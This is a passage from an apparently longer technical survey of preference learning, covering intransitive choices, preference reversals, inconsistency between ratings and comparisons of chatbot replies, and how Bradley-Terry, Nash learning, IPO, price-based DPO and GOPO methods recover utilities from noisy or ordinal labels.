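To show that a person has no single utility function, sceptics need inconsistencies that random error can't explain. Someone who wavers between two similar replies may still have a utility function, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Sceptics have looked for the stronger kind of inconsistency mostly in choices between gambles.

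### Cycles in one person's choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to show that people's choices can form predictable cycles. His main experiment used five gambles, shown here with the prizes that a later replication converted to 2007 dollars.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $28.00 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $26.60 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $25.20 |
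| d | 10 in 24 | $23.80 |
| e | 11 in 24 | $22.40 |

The gambles ran from a to e, each with a smaller prize than the one before but one more chance in 24 of winning. People saw the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Suppose someone takes the bigger prize when the chances differ by only one in 24, but takes the likelier gamble when they differ by more. She will choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

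Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble she chose more than half the time, and reported significant cycles in five of the eight.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, dispute this result. They point out that a corrected version of Tversky's statistical test finds a significant cycle in only one student. They also argue that a person's majority choices can form a cycle even if her preferences never do. Their example is an academic who meets a student at an alumni center, a library or a coffee shop. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, which varies with the day of the week. She ranks the places center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, center on Wednesdays;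 and coffee shop, center, library on Fridays. Over many weeks, she picks the center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the center, each two thirds of the time.

They therefore test whether a person could have had a transitive ranking on every occasion, even if the ranking changed between occasions. Transitivity then requires that, for any three options,

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

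The academic only just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. To pass, someone who chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, and y over z equally often, must choose x over z at least 80 percent of the time.

Six of Tversky's eight students broke this condition somewhere, but only one did so by clearly more than chance would explain, and another was on the borderline. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, and added two more sets of gambles. One student broke the condition significantly on two of the three sets, and no other student did so on any. With 54 tests at the 5 percent level, two or three significant failures could easily occur by chance. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it detected violations in 77 percent of simulated data sets generated from choice probabilities that broke the condition.

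However, the test doesn't rule out every kind of cycle. A person whose preferences run in a cycle one way on half of days and in the opposite direction on the rest would choose each option in a pair half the time and pass easily. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might explain the same data. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also questions their assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for every choice.

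In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) defend Tversky's criterion of majority choices. They reanalysed his experiment and six replications with a model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances. The model fitted most people's choices very well, and many of those choices formed the majority cycles it predicted. They report that between one and five of Tversky's original 18 students had intransitive preferences, depending on the analysis. *Risky decision making* reports that several recent attempts failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

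Other gambles may produce cycles more often. Suppose gamble A pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal probability, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. If each gamble is played separately, A pays more than B five times in nine, B more than C five times in nine, and C more than A five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, Butler and Pogrebna ran experiments based on this paradox and concluded that the cycles they found reflected real intransitive preferences rather than noise.

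True cycles within one person therefore seem uncommon, at least for gambles like Tversky's. But that doesn't give the learner a single fixed ranking. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the academic's choices would give all three places the same score and predict even odds for every pair, although she never chooses at random, because her location is hidden context. A place's expected utility in the hidden-context sense, averaged over the days of the week, could still be well defined, but her choices alone wouldn't reveal it.

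### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People contradict themselves more reliably when the form of the question changes. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose between a bet with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, and later to bid for each separately. People who had chosen the bet with the better chance often bid more for the one with the bigger prize.

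Suppose someone chooses a 90 percent chance of $10 over a 20 percent chance of $50, but prices the first bet at $8 and the second at $12. If those prices accurately reflect what the bets are worth to her, she should have chosen the second. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, writes that such reversals seem to imply either that preferences are intransitive or that they depend on how the question is asked.

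One way to tell these apart is to offer her a sure $10, which lies between her two prices. If she prefers the long shot to $10 and $10 to the safer bet, her choices form a cycle. If she prefers $10 to the long shot, her choices may be consistent, and her $12 price for the long shot was too high.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found that intransitivity can't adequately explain preference reversals. The main cause was that people overpriced bets with a small chance of a large prize. When people price a bet in dollars, they seem to give more weight to its payoffs, which are also in dollars.

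Many psychologists have concluded more broadly that people often have no stored preference to look up and instead construct one when asked. This is most plausible for unfamiliar options. Someone who drinks coffee every day will probably favour it over tea however she is asked, but she is unlikely to have a settled view on whether a chatbot should give two examples or three. On the strongest version of this view, there is no fact about which bet a person prefers until somebody asks, and different questions create different preferences.

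The evidence on overpricing fits a milder version of this case. If people's choices are mostly consistent with each other but conflict with the prices they state, an analyst can treat the prices as biased measurements and correct them, as Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker did with the standard gamble. But the analyst has to assume that choices are better evidence than prices, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that no amount of behaviour can establish a normative assumption of this kind.

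### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies

Judgments of chatbot replies also seem to depend on the form of the question, although the best-known figure is easy to misread. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgments of 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Some annotators rated each reply separately from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies and chose one or called them equal. The researchers then compared the two ratings in each pair to see which reply they favored. The ratings and the direct comparisons disagreed on 59.4 percent of pairs.

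Most of these disagreements involved a tie. In 45 percent of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner, which will happen often if two decent replies both get a 6. The methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2 percent of pairs. Even so, the agreement was poor. The ratings' verdicts matched the direct comparisons in 40.6 percent of pairs, compared with about 33 percent if the ratings' verdicts were shuffled among the pairs.

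These results can't show how often one person contradicts herself, because different people rated and compared the replies. Even annotators who answered the same question often disagreed. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority verdict of three others and found an agreement score of only 62.7 percent, with half credit when just one side called a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both ratings and comparisons, so differences between people can't explain its inconsistency. Its ratings and comparisons differed on 58 percent of pairs, though they favored opposite replies on only about 9 percent.

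Which kind of training data looked better also depended on whether people compared or rated the replies in the final evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the chosen replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the replies instead, the ratings-trained model did slightly better, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3.

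*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later measured the same kind of inconsistency in AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human annotators. The study tested 13 language models, including some of the leading ones of 2025. The most consistent judge's scores agreed with its own comparisons 78 percent of the time when the replies came from chatbots of very different ability, but the highest rate was 42 percent when one capable chatbot had written all the replies.

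Feng and colleagues suspected that the judges changed their criteria from one pair to the next, like the buyer of Christmas ornaments who looked at a different colour in each comparison. They had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of replies. This made judges 16 percent less likely to change their verdict when the two replies swapped places.

In both studies, inconsistency was greatest when the replies seemed close in quality. That is reassuring if such replies really are almost equally good, because mistakes about which is better then matter little.

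### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that two replies can seem close even when one is much better. Annotators have limited time, and some differences are hard to notice. Two programs may look equally good although one has a serious security flaw. Xing's model of a comparison is

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β · Δ.

Δ is how much better A would seem to the annotator if she considered everything relevant. β is the attention multiplier, which is close to zero when the difference is hard to see. η is a default tendency, such as favouring the first reply or the more confident one. All three can vary from pair to pair.

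Suppose η is zero. The log odds are 0.2 both when Δ is 0.2 and β is 1 and when Δ is 4 and β is 0.05, so annotators choose A 55 percent of the time in either case. The replies in the first pair are nearly equal and those in the second differ by 20 times as much, but the Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs the same small gap.

In this model, the annotator has a utility function, but her comparisons can look as though she has none. When her attention varies from pair to pair, her answers may not fit any set of scores, whereas constant attention only changes the unit of the scores.

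A simple test shows whether such scores exist. Write ℓ(A,B) for the log odds of choosing A over B. If each option has a Bradley-Terry score r, then ℓ(A,B) = r(A) − r(B), and going round a cycle gives

ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Conversely, if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle and the comparisons connect all the options, we can give one option a score of zero and find each other option's score by adding the log odds along a path to it from the first. The sum doesn't depend on the path, because two paths with different sums would form a cycle whose total wasn't zero.

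This condition is stricter than transitivity. The academic's log odds are each log 2, or 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 around the cycle. The condition can also fail even when every majority choice agrees with a single ranking.

### How every majority can be right and the ranking wrong

Xing gives an example in which options A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no default tendencies. People can easily see that B is better than C, but find it hard to see how good A is.

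| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Gap in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2/3 ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8/3 ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10/3 ε |

All the log odds are positive, so the majority is right about every pair. But the sum round the cycle is ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores fits exactly. A learner who fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway gets the best compromise. When the log odds are small and each pair is equally common, this is approximately the least-squares fit. If C's score is zero, it minimizes

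(r(A) − r(B) − ε)² + (r(A) − ε)² + (r(B) − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε, so r(A) = 8/3 ε and r(B) = 10/3 ε. The model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better and most people say so when they compare the two.

If ε is 0.4, A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, while B beats C 88 percent of the time. A's average win rate is 60 percent, but B's is 64 percent because its frequent wins against C outweigh its losses to A. When every pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores rank the options in the order of these averages (the Borda counts).

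The result also depends on how often the researchers ask about each pair. In the least-squares approximation, A ranks first if they ask people to compare A and B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Collecting more answers in the original proportions would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking.

A better model can't solve the problem from the same data. Xing shows that if default tendencies can differ freely between pairs, any utilities can explain the observed choices. Even without default tendencies, the choices can be explained by any utilities that give the higher value to the option most people chose in each pair. The choices in the example fit utilities of 100, 1 and 0 as well as they fit 2, 1 and 0.

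But limited attention alone can't explain a cycle of majorities like Tversky's. Without default tendencies, low attention can bring a choice closer to fifty-fifty but can't turn a majority against the better option. Such a cycle also requires default tendencies that favour different options in different pairs.

### Looking for cycles in real votes

Xing tested the condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two language models. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

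The log odds are the sum of a part that the best-fitting scores explain and a remainder made up of cycles. The cyclic part accounts for 31 percent of the total sum of squares in the example with A, B and C, and 4.2 percent in the Chatbot Arena votes. Some of that 4.2 percent is noise, because even votes generated from a perfect Bradley-Terry model produce small cycles by chance. In 2,000 simulations of such votes, the cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent, and the observed share was higher than in nearly all of them (p = 0.008).

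A single score for each model therefore fits the votes closely but not exactly. The best scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison (a fair coin toss contains 1 bit), or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise. The evidence for cycles was weaker when Xing counted each tie as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

The test also can't show that limited attention caused the cycles. Different people voted on different prompts, and a group can produce cycles even if each member has a transitive ranking, just as the academic's choices did over different days. Xing estimated the largest excess for coding prompts, where checking a reply may take more attention, but found no excess for mathematics, which is often hard to check too. The data for each subject were also sparse.

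To tell close pairs from hidden differences, researchers need evidence beyond the choice itself. Xing analyzed response times from an older experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in each of the 31,854 trials. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave a little (0.035 bits).

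The same difference also affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', which is direct evidence that β varies. For a given difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as one step of real difference. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

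It is less clear that response times would reveal a hidden flaw in a chatbot's reply. An annotator who struggles to find the difference may take a long time, but one who never suspects a flaw may answer quickly. The experiment with the bars can't settle this because it measured how well people saw a simple difference in angle, not whether they thought to look for one.

### Learning without a single score

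Some training methods avoid the Bradley-Terry model. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, the developer trains a preference model that takes two replies together and predicts how often people would choose the first. The model gives each pair its own probability, so it can represent cyclic preferences. The developer then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing replies (possibly at random), that no other policy beats more than half the time. Raheja and Pochhi describe this as the equilibrium of a game between two language models.

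Suppose people choose reply A over B 60 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and C over A 70 percent of the time. Any chatbot that always gives the same reply loses to one that gives a different reply. The equilibrium is to give A with probability 4/7, B with probability 2/7 and C with probability 1/7. Against this mixture, A wins

4/7 × 0.5 + 2/7 × 0.6 + 1/7 × 0.3 = 0.5

of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.5 for B and C. The Bradley-Terry model would instead give B the highest score, because B's average win rate against the others is 65 percent.

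Training does not always reach the equilibrium. If a language model always learns to beat its latest version, it can cycle forever from A to C to B and back to A. Raheja and Pochhi cite a newer algorithm that settles at the equilibrium.

Nash learning would get Xing's example right. A beats both B and C, so the equilibrium is always to choose A. But it succeeds there because the majority is right in every comparison. If most annotators miss a security flaw and prefer the program that contains it, Nash learning will favor that program too. The method also assumes that each pair of replies has a stable win rate, regardless of who answers or how the question is asked. And it doesn't account for the strength of people's preferences, so a reply that wins most comparisons may have a lower average utility than another reply.

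Identity preference optimization, which Azar and colleagues proposed, changes less. Developers still train the language model directly on comparisons, as in DPO, but they maximize its average win rate against a fixed source of replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. DPO in effect uses the log odds of winning, which grow without limit as the win rate approaches 100 percent. Raising a win rate from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3 to the log odds, while going from 50 to 51 percent adds only 0.04. Measured by win rate, the rise from 50 to 51 percent is the slightly larger gain.

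For a winning reply y_w and a losing reply y_l, the loss can be written as

loss = (g − 1)², where g = β · log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)).

Here β is the size of the penalty, as in DPO. If A always beats B, training aims for a fixed gap g of 1. If A beats B with probability p, the target for g is 1 when A wins and −1 when it loses. The average loss is p(g − 1)² + (1 − p)(g + 1)², which is smallest at g = 2p − 1, so a reply that wins 70 percent of the time gets a gap of 0.4.

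This method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, but it still gives each reply a single number, its average win rate against the chosen alternatives. If all three options in Xing's example were equally common among those alternatives, the method would make the same mistake and favour B, because B's average win rate is higher than A's. Changing the alternatives could reverse the result, even if nobody's preferences had changed.

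Neither method can recover a difference that annotators didn't notice. For the two programs, giving annotators extra time or a tool that tests the code would help more, because that could change which program they choose.

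## Can comparisons show how much better one option is?

Suppose a person has a single utility function, notices every relevant difference between two replies, and is the only one whose standard matters, perhaps because she is the developer. Her comparisons then show which reply she prefers, but choosing the model with the highest expected utility also requires knowing how strongly she prefers it.

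### What win rates measure

The claim that win rates show how much better one option is rests on an old and well-supported finding. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) reviews evidence that people answer correctly more often when two stimuli differ more. The same pattern appears when there is no correct answer, as with favourite colours, and when people choose between gambles.

Whitfill and Slocum object with two pairs of replies. In the first, the only difference is an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would choose the better reply almost every time in both pairs. If the better reply wins 99 percent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts the gap at log 99, or about 4.6, in both pairs.

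As with the red and blue buses, comparing each reply with less similar ones would help, because people would still prefer the misspelled reply to most weak answers but would prefer nearly anything to the dangerous one. But if people always reject the dangerous reply, we can't tell from their choices whether it is ten or a thousand times as bad as a useless one.

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that less random choices aren't necessarily better, because randomness reflects how often someone picks the better option and not how much utility her mistakes lose. For example, if 95 pairs differ by a spelling mistake worth 1 unit of utility and five differ by a medical error worth 100, an annotator who checks only spelling and guesses on the rest judges 97.5 percent of the pairs correctly on average but loses 250 units. One who checks only the medicine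 judges 52.5 percent correctly and loses 47.5 units. The paper also shows that the payment a person would require to give up her chosen option does reflect the stakes, provided that it is measured in units of utility.

Win rates can even favor the option with lower expected utility, as they did for the Pell Grant information. The same can happen with one person whose mood varies, if she slightly prefers A on most occasions and strongly prefers B on the rest. A wins most of the comparisons, but B can have the higher expected utility in the hidden-context sense. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that one can't infer anything about average utilities from choices without some assumption about the noise.

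They show that response times can sometimes replace that assumption. People usually decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly, so someone who rarely prefers B, but does so strongly, should choose it quickly. If she chooses B more slowly than A, an analyst can rule out this pattern of preferences. *ResponseRank* also treats response times as evidence of preference strength, but compares them only within groups such as one annotator's answers.

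Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one label for each pair, so there is no win rate to observe. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts typical reward-modelling datasets, where each reply appears in just one comparison, with Chatbot Arena, where 130 language models had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons each, on average.

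A reward model can get around this by pooling evidence from similar replies. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gaps between a network's scores converge to the true gaps as the number of comparisons grows. This largely answers the complaint about single labels, but the proof assumes that annotators' errors have the same distribution for every pair, and the spelling mistake violates that assumption.

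### Two prompts and two models

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always find the developer's preferred model. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. Suppose one prompt is a medical question, which the first model answers better, and the other asks for a short story, which the second model writes better.

Suppose two developers, a clinic and a publisher, agree about which reply to each prompt is better, so they give exactly the same comparisons. The better medical answer is worth 100 to the clinic and the better story 0.2. For the publisher, these values are reversed. The clinic should therefore choose the first model and the publisher the second. An algorithm given only the comparisons must recommend the same model to both, so it is wrong for one of them.

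The theorem assumes that the developer's preferences over models meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and that each label records her preference between two replies to the same prompt without error. More labels therefore don't help. But because the labels contain no errors, the theorem can't refute the claim that errors reveal strength of preference. Whitfill and Slocum rely on examples like the spelling mistake to refute that claim.

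The proof also depends on a trade-off between prompts. If the developer could train a model that gave both the better medical answer and the better story, the clinic and the publisher would both choose it. The theorem only rules out algorithms that succeed for every possible preference. An algorithm that assumed medical errors matter more than style would often be right. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly notes that comparisons can't identify the best outcome exactly but may still lead to a nearly optimal one.

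What the comparisons lack is a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum show that two reward functions r and r′ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, as with an ordinary reward model's scores, but the scale factor a must be the same for every prompt. Comparing whole models could supply the missing information. The clinic and the publisher would respond differently if asked whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better story.

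### Training on prices

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to train on stated prices. They change the DPO loss to

loss = (g − w)²,

where w is the stated price and g is the reward gap implied by the language model's probabilities. Identity preference optimization has the same loss with 1 in place of w, so it treats every win alike. If prices measure differences in utility and cover every prompt and pair of replies, a reward fitted to them always identifies the best model.

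They tested the idea with CardinalPrefs, their dataset of more than 25,000 prices. Each training pair had a price from only one annotator. On a small separate set, annotators agreed with each other about 67 percent of the time.

A model trained on the prices had a 56 percent lower squared error on held-out prices than one trained on comparisons. The prices must therefore contain more than noise, although the test favours the model that was trained to predict them. Whitfill and Slocum also found that the distribution of prices has a sharper peak than a logistic curve, and they treat this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That argument is weak because the Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic errors for any one pair but implies nothing about how the true gaps vary between pairs.

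Their most direct test used two models whose replies differed on only three prompts. Annotators compared and priced the replies, then chose the model they preferred overall. Training could only adjust how much weight to put on each model. In effect, training on comparisons favours the model that wins on at least two of the three prompts, while training on prices favours the model whose advantages add up to a higher price.

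Prices correctly identified the preferred model in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and comparisons did so in 83.3 percent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where prices were right 92 percent of the time and comparisons 33 percent. These last two figures add up to more than 100 percent because either choice counted as correct when an annotator liked both models equally. The excess implies 12 such ties, and prices were right in 32 of the other 36 cases.

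This is good evidence that people's prices fit their own overall judgments. But the annotators had already priced the replies and may have added up those prices when choosing a model. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one because its early results were promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage.

In a second experiment, a reward model provided the feedback in place of a human. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the exact gap between the reward model's scores for two replies, and another copy only on which reply scored higher. The first copy achieved a 50 percent higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the second did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps.

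Whitfill and Slocum infer that gap data would be worth collecting even if it were ten times as scarce. However, real prices are much noisier than these gaps. The simulated comparisons also contained no errors, so they couldn't reveal strength of preference in the way the Bradley-Terry model requires. In an earlier test by Christiano and colleagues, also with error-free answers, comparisons had worked better than exact scores on robot tasks, so Whitfill and Slocum's result may also depend on the task and on how the learner uses the numbers.

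The third experiment trained the same small model on the real prices. The table shows how often, in percent, each version favoured the reply the annotator preferred.

| Held-out pairs | Trained on comparisons | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, weighted equally | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Weighted by stated price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
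| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |

Training on prices seems to have shifted the model's focus from style to substance, as intended. But most of these results are close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and they depend heavily on the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the scores in the first row were 50 and 65 percent. With a stronger one, both were 34 percent, below chance.

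On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, the price-trained model won 5.9 percent of the time and the comparison-trained model 3.8 percent. That is about 55 percent more wins, but both models lost the great majority of comparisons. Only an experiment with a much stronger model could show whether training on prices improves a modern chatbot.

People's stated prices may not match what they would really pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that finds no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. *LifeVal* (2026) compared what people said they would pay for AI help with everyday tasks to outside measures such as household spending and wages, and found only a moderate correlation (R² of about 0.4). Those measures are imperfect too, since what households spend on lawyers isn't the same as what AI help with a legal problem is worth to them.

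### When rankings hide the best strategy

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about unlimited, error-free comparisons. It describes training as teaching a model which of its existing strategies to use for each query. The model can't recognise every query perfectly, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them.

In their simplest example, a model must use one strategy for three different queries. The table gives utilities that fit the example. A strategy's Borda points are the number of rivals it beats on each query, added up over the three queries.

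| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

C is the best strategy overall, although it doesn't give the best answer to any query. Standard RLHF follows the Borda count and chooses A. Nash learning would also choose A, because A beats each of the others on two of the three queries. No algorithm can identify C as the best from these rankings alone, because the rankings would be the same if C's utilities were 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and A would then be best.

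Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its reasoning, is often a strategy like C. It makes answers to easy problems longer than necessary but prevents some serious mistakes on hard ones. To see how annotators might judge it, they generated two correct answers to each of 50 maths and reasoning problems, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

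That supports only part of their argument. Both answers were always correct, so the experiment left out cases in which backtracking corrects a wrong answer. Comparisons that included those cases would presumably reward backtracking more often.

Their general theorem covers every training algorithm and every pretrained model, if there are far more possible queries than strategies. For some utilities, the best model training could have produced is better than the one it does produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m, where m is the number of strategies. With 100 times as many strategies, this worst-case bound is 10 times as large. The theorem doesn't show how much a typical developer loses.

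Noisy choices don't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose people choose A over B with probability

u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)).

This is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of the utilities. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give A a 75 percent chance of winning, but so do 0.009 and 0.003. We can infer the ratio between two utilities from the win rate, but not how much the query matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case factor then grows at least in proportion to m. So win rates can settle trade-offs between prompts only if a given score gap represents the same difference in utility on every prompt, and comparisons within prompts can't test whether it does.

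A little cardinal information can help a great deal. For example, annotators might flag especially bad replies or say how strong a few of their preferences are. Zhao and colleagues cite a method that keeps the worst-case factor below a fixed limit for any number of strategies, m. The number of questions about preference strength it needs grows only with (log m)².

### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need to measure how much better one reply is than another, because its purpose is to identify good replies. They conclude that any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. This is correct if a developer generates several replies to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 1,000.

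Knowing the order of preference is no longer enough when the result is uncertain, even for a single prompt. Suppose a chatbot can either guess what an ambiguous question means or ask the user. Which it should do depends on how good asking is compared with a right guess and a wrong one, just as the two travellers' choices depended on how good Bangkok was compared with Cardiff and Amsterdam.

Ordinary RLHF also uses the sizes of the scores when it balances reward against drift from the original model. Doubling every score leaves their ranking unchanged but has the same effect as halving the penalty β, so training shifts the model further towards high-scoring replies.

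The argument also fails when improving one reply makes another worse. To see whether this happens in practice, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO training run. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. A higher loss doesn't always mean a worse reply, but the result suggests that training trades some prompts off against others.

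The best recent evidence for relying on order comes from *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which modifies a popular training method called GRPO. GRPO generates several replies to a prompt, scores them, then subtracts the average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. GOPO keeps only the ranking and replaces the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 2 for the best reply to −2 for the worst.

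GOPO reached GRPO's best held-out reward in about half as many training steps on summarisation and chat, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. After equal amounts of training, GPT-5 usually preferred GOPO's replies to GRPO's, though rarely by more than 60 to 40. Choi and colleagues attribute the gains to discarding the sizes of the reward model's scores, which are often unreliable. The gains may also come from GOPO making larger updates. With eight replies per prompt, the average square of the numbers it assigns to replies is about 1.7 times that of GRPO's.

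The experiment can't test whether differences in importance between prompts matter, because GRPO removes them too. It converts two replies' scores to −1 and 1 whether they were 0 and 100 or 0 and 0.2. A developer who collected prices and then trained with either method would lose most of the information about which prompts matter more.

### Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better"

One compromise is to have annotators choose a reply and say whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The developer treats each label as a range of possible gaps between the two replies. For example, "slightly better" might mean a gap between 0 and 1, "better" a gap between 1 and 3, and "much better" anything above 3. *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns these cut-offs from the data, along with the reward model's scores.

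Such labels can distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous advice even if each pair has only one label and nobody makes an error. They can also distinguish the clinic from the publisher, because the clinic would call the medical answer much better and the story slightly better, and the publisher would do the reverse.

But these labels don't remove the problem altogether. A gap of 5 and a gap of 100 would both be labelled "much better". With the cut-offs above, three slight improvements could be worth a total of 0.3 or 2.7, so they might or might not outweigh one improvement labelled "better". Learned cut-offs don't avoid this, because the method expresses them in units of the assumed random error, and one unit may not represent the same amount of utility on every prompt.

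Annotators may also grade each pair by the standards of its own prompt. A much better limerick and a much better diagnosis could get the same label, although the diagnosis matters far more. Asking for a price encourages people to use one scale for both. A developer might get a similar effect with clear instructions, for example by telling annotators to reserve "much better" for differences that could affect someone's health or money.

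Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to call two replies equal unless one is significantly better. These coarser labels would stop spelling mistakes from counting as much as medical errors, but they only suit tasks where small improvements hardly matter. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* argues for finer labels, because a plain choice between two replies doesn't record ties and slight preferences that could help a reward model learn.

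A developer could also combine graded labels with prices. Pricing a small sample of pairs from each grade would give a rough estimate of how many slight improvements are worth one large one. The sample would need to cover many kinds of prompt to check whether "much better" is worth about as much for a limerick as for a diagnosis.

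## What each method returns when labels are noisy or come from different people

Even if a developer wants to learn only one person's preferences, that person's comparisons may not show how strong those preferences are. Training labels also usually come from many people, who make mistakes, apply different standards and want different things. Preference learning and rating regression both reduce these labels to one score per reply, but they average different quantities.

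Siththaranjan and colleagues treat all these influences as hidden context, the z in u(a, z). If z contains a separate random error for each option, the result is Thurstone's model. But z can also stand for a person's mood, the instructions she received or who she is. The learner sees only how often one option beats another, averaged over z, so one person who wavers can produce the same data as two people who disagree.

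Below, "mean utility" is expected utility in the hidden-context sense.

### Average wins and average utility

Least-squares regression on ratings returns each option's mean utility, provided that ratings rise linearly with utility and everyone uses the same scale. A Bradley-Terry model ranks the options by Borda count instead. To see why, recall that the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If annotators compare all pairs equally often and s(a) is the score of option a, then

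Borda count of a = (1/n) · Σ σ(s(a) − s(c)),

where the sum runs over all n options c, and a counts as half a win against itself. The right-hand side rises with s(a) and depends on nothing else about a. An option with more wins must therefore have a higher score. This argument doesn't require the Bradley-Terry model to be true.

In the college chatbot example, where richer students lose 1 unit and poorer ones gain 10, regression on accurate ratings scores the Pell Grant information 1.2 above the alternative. The information loses 80 percent of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to the alternative. If the poorer students gained 1,000 units instead of 10, the regression score would rise to 199.2 and the Bradley-Terry score would still be −1.39. Both methods would score the information below the alternative if the poorer students gained less than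 4 units.

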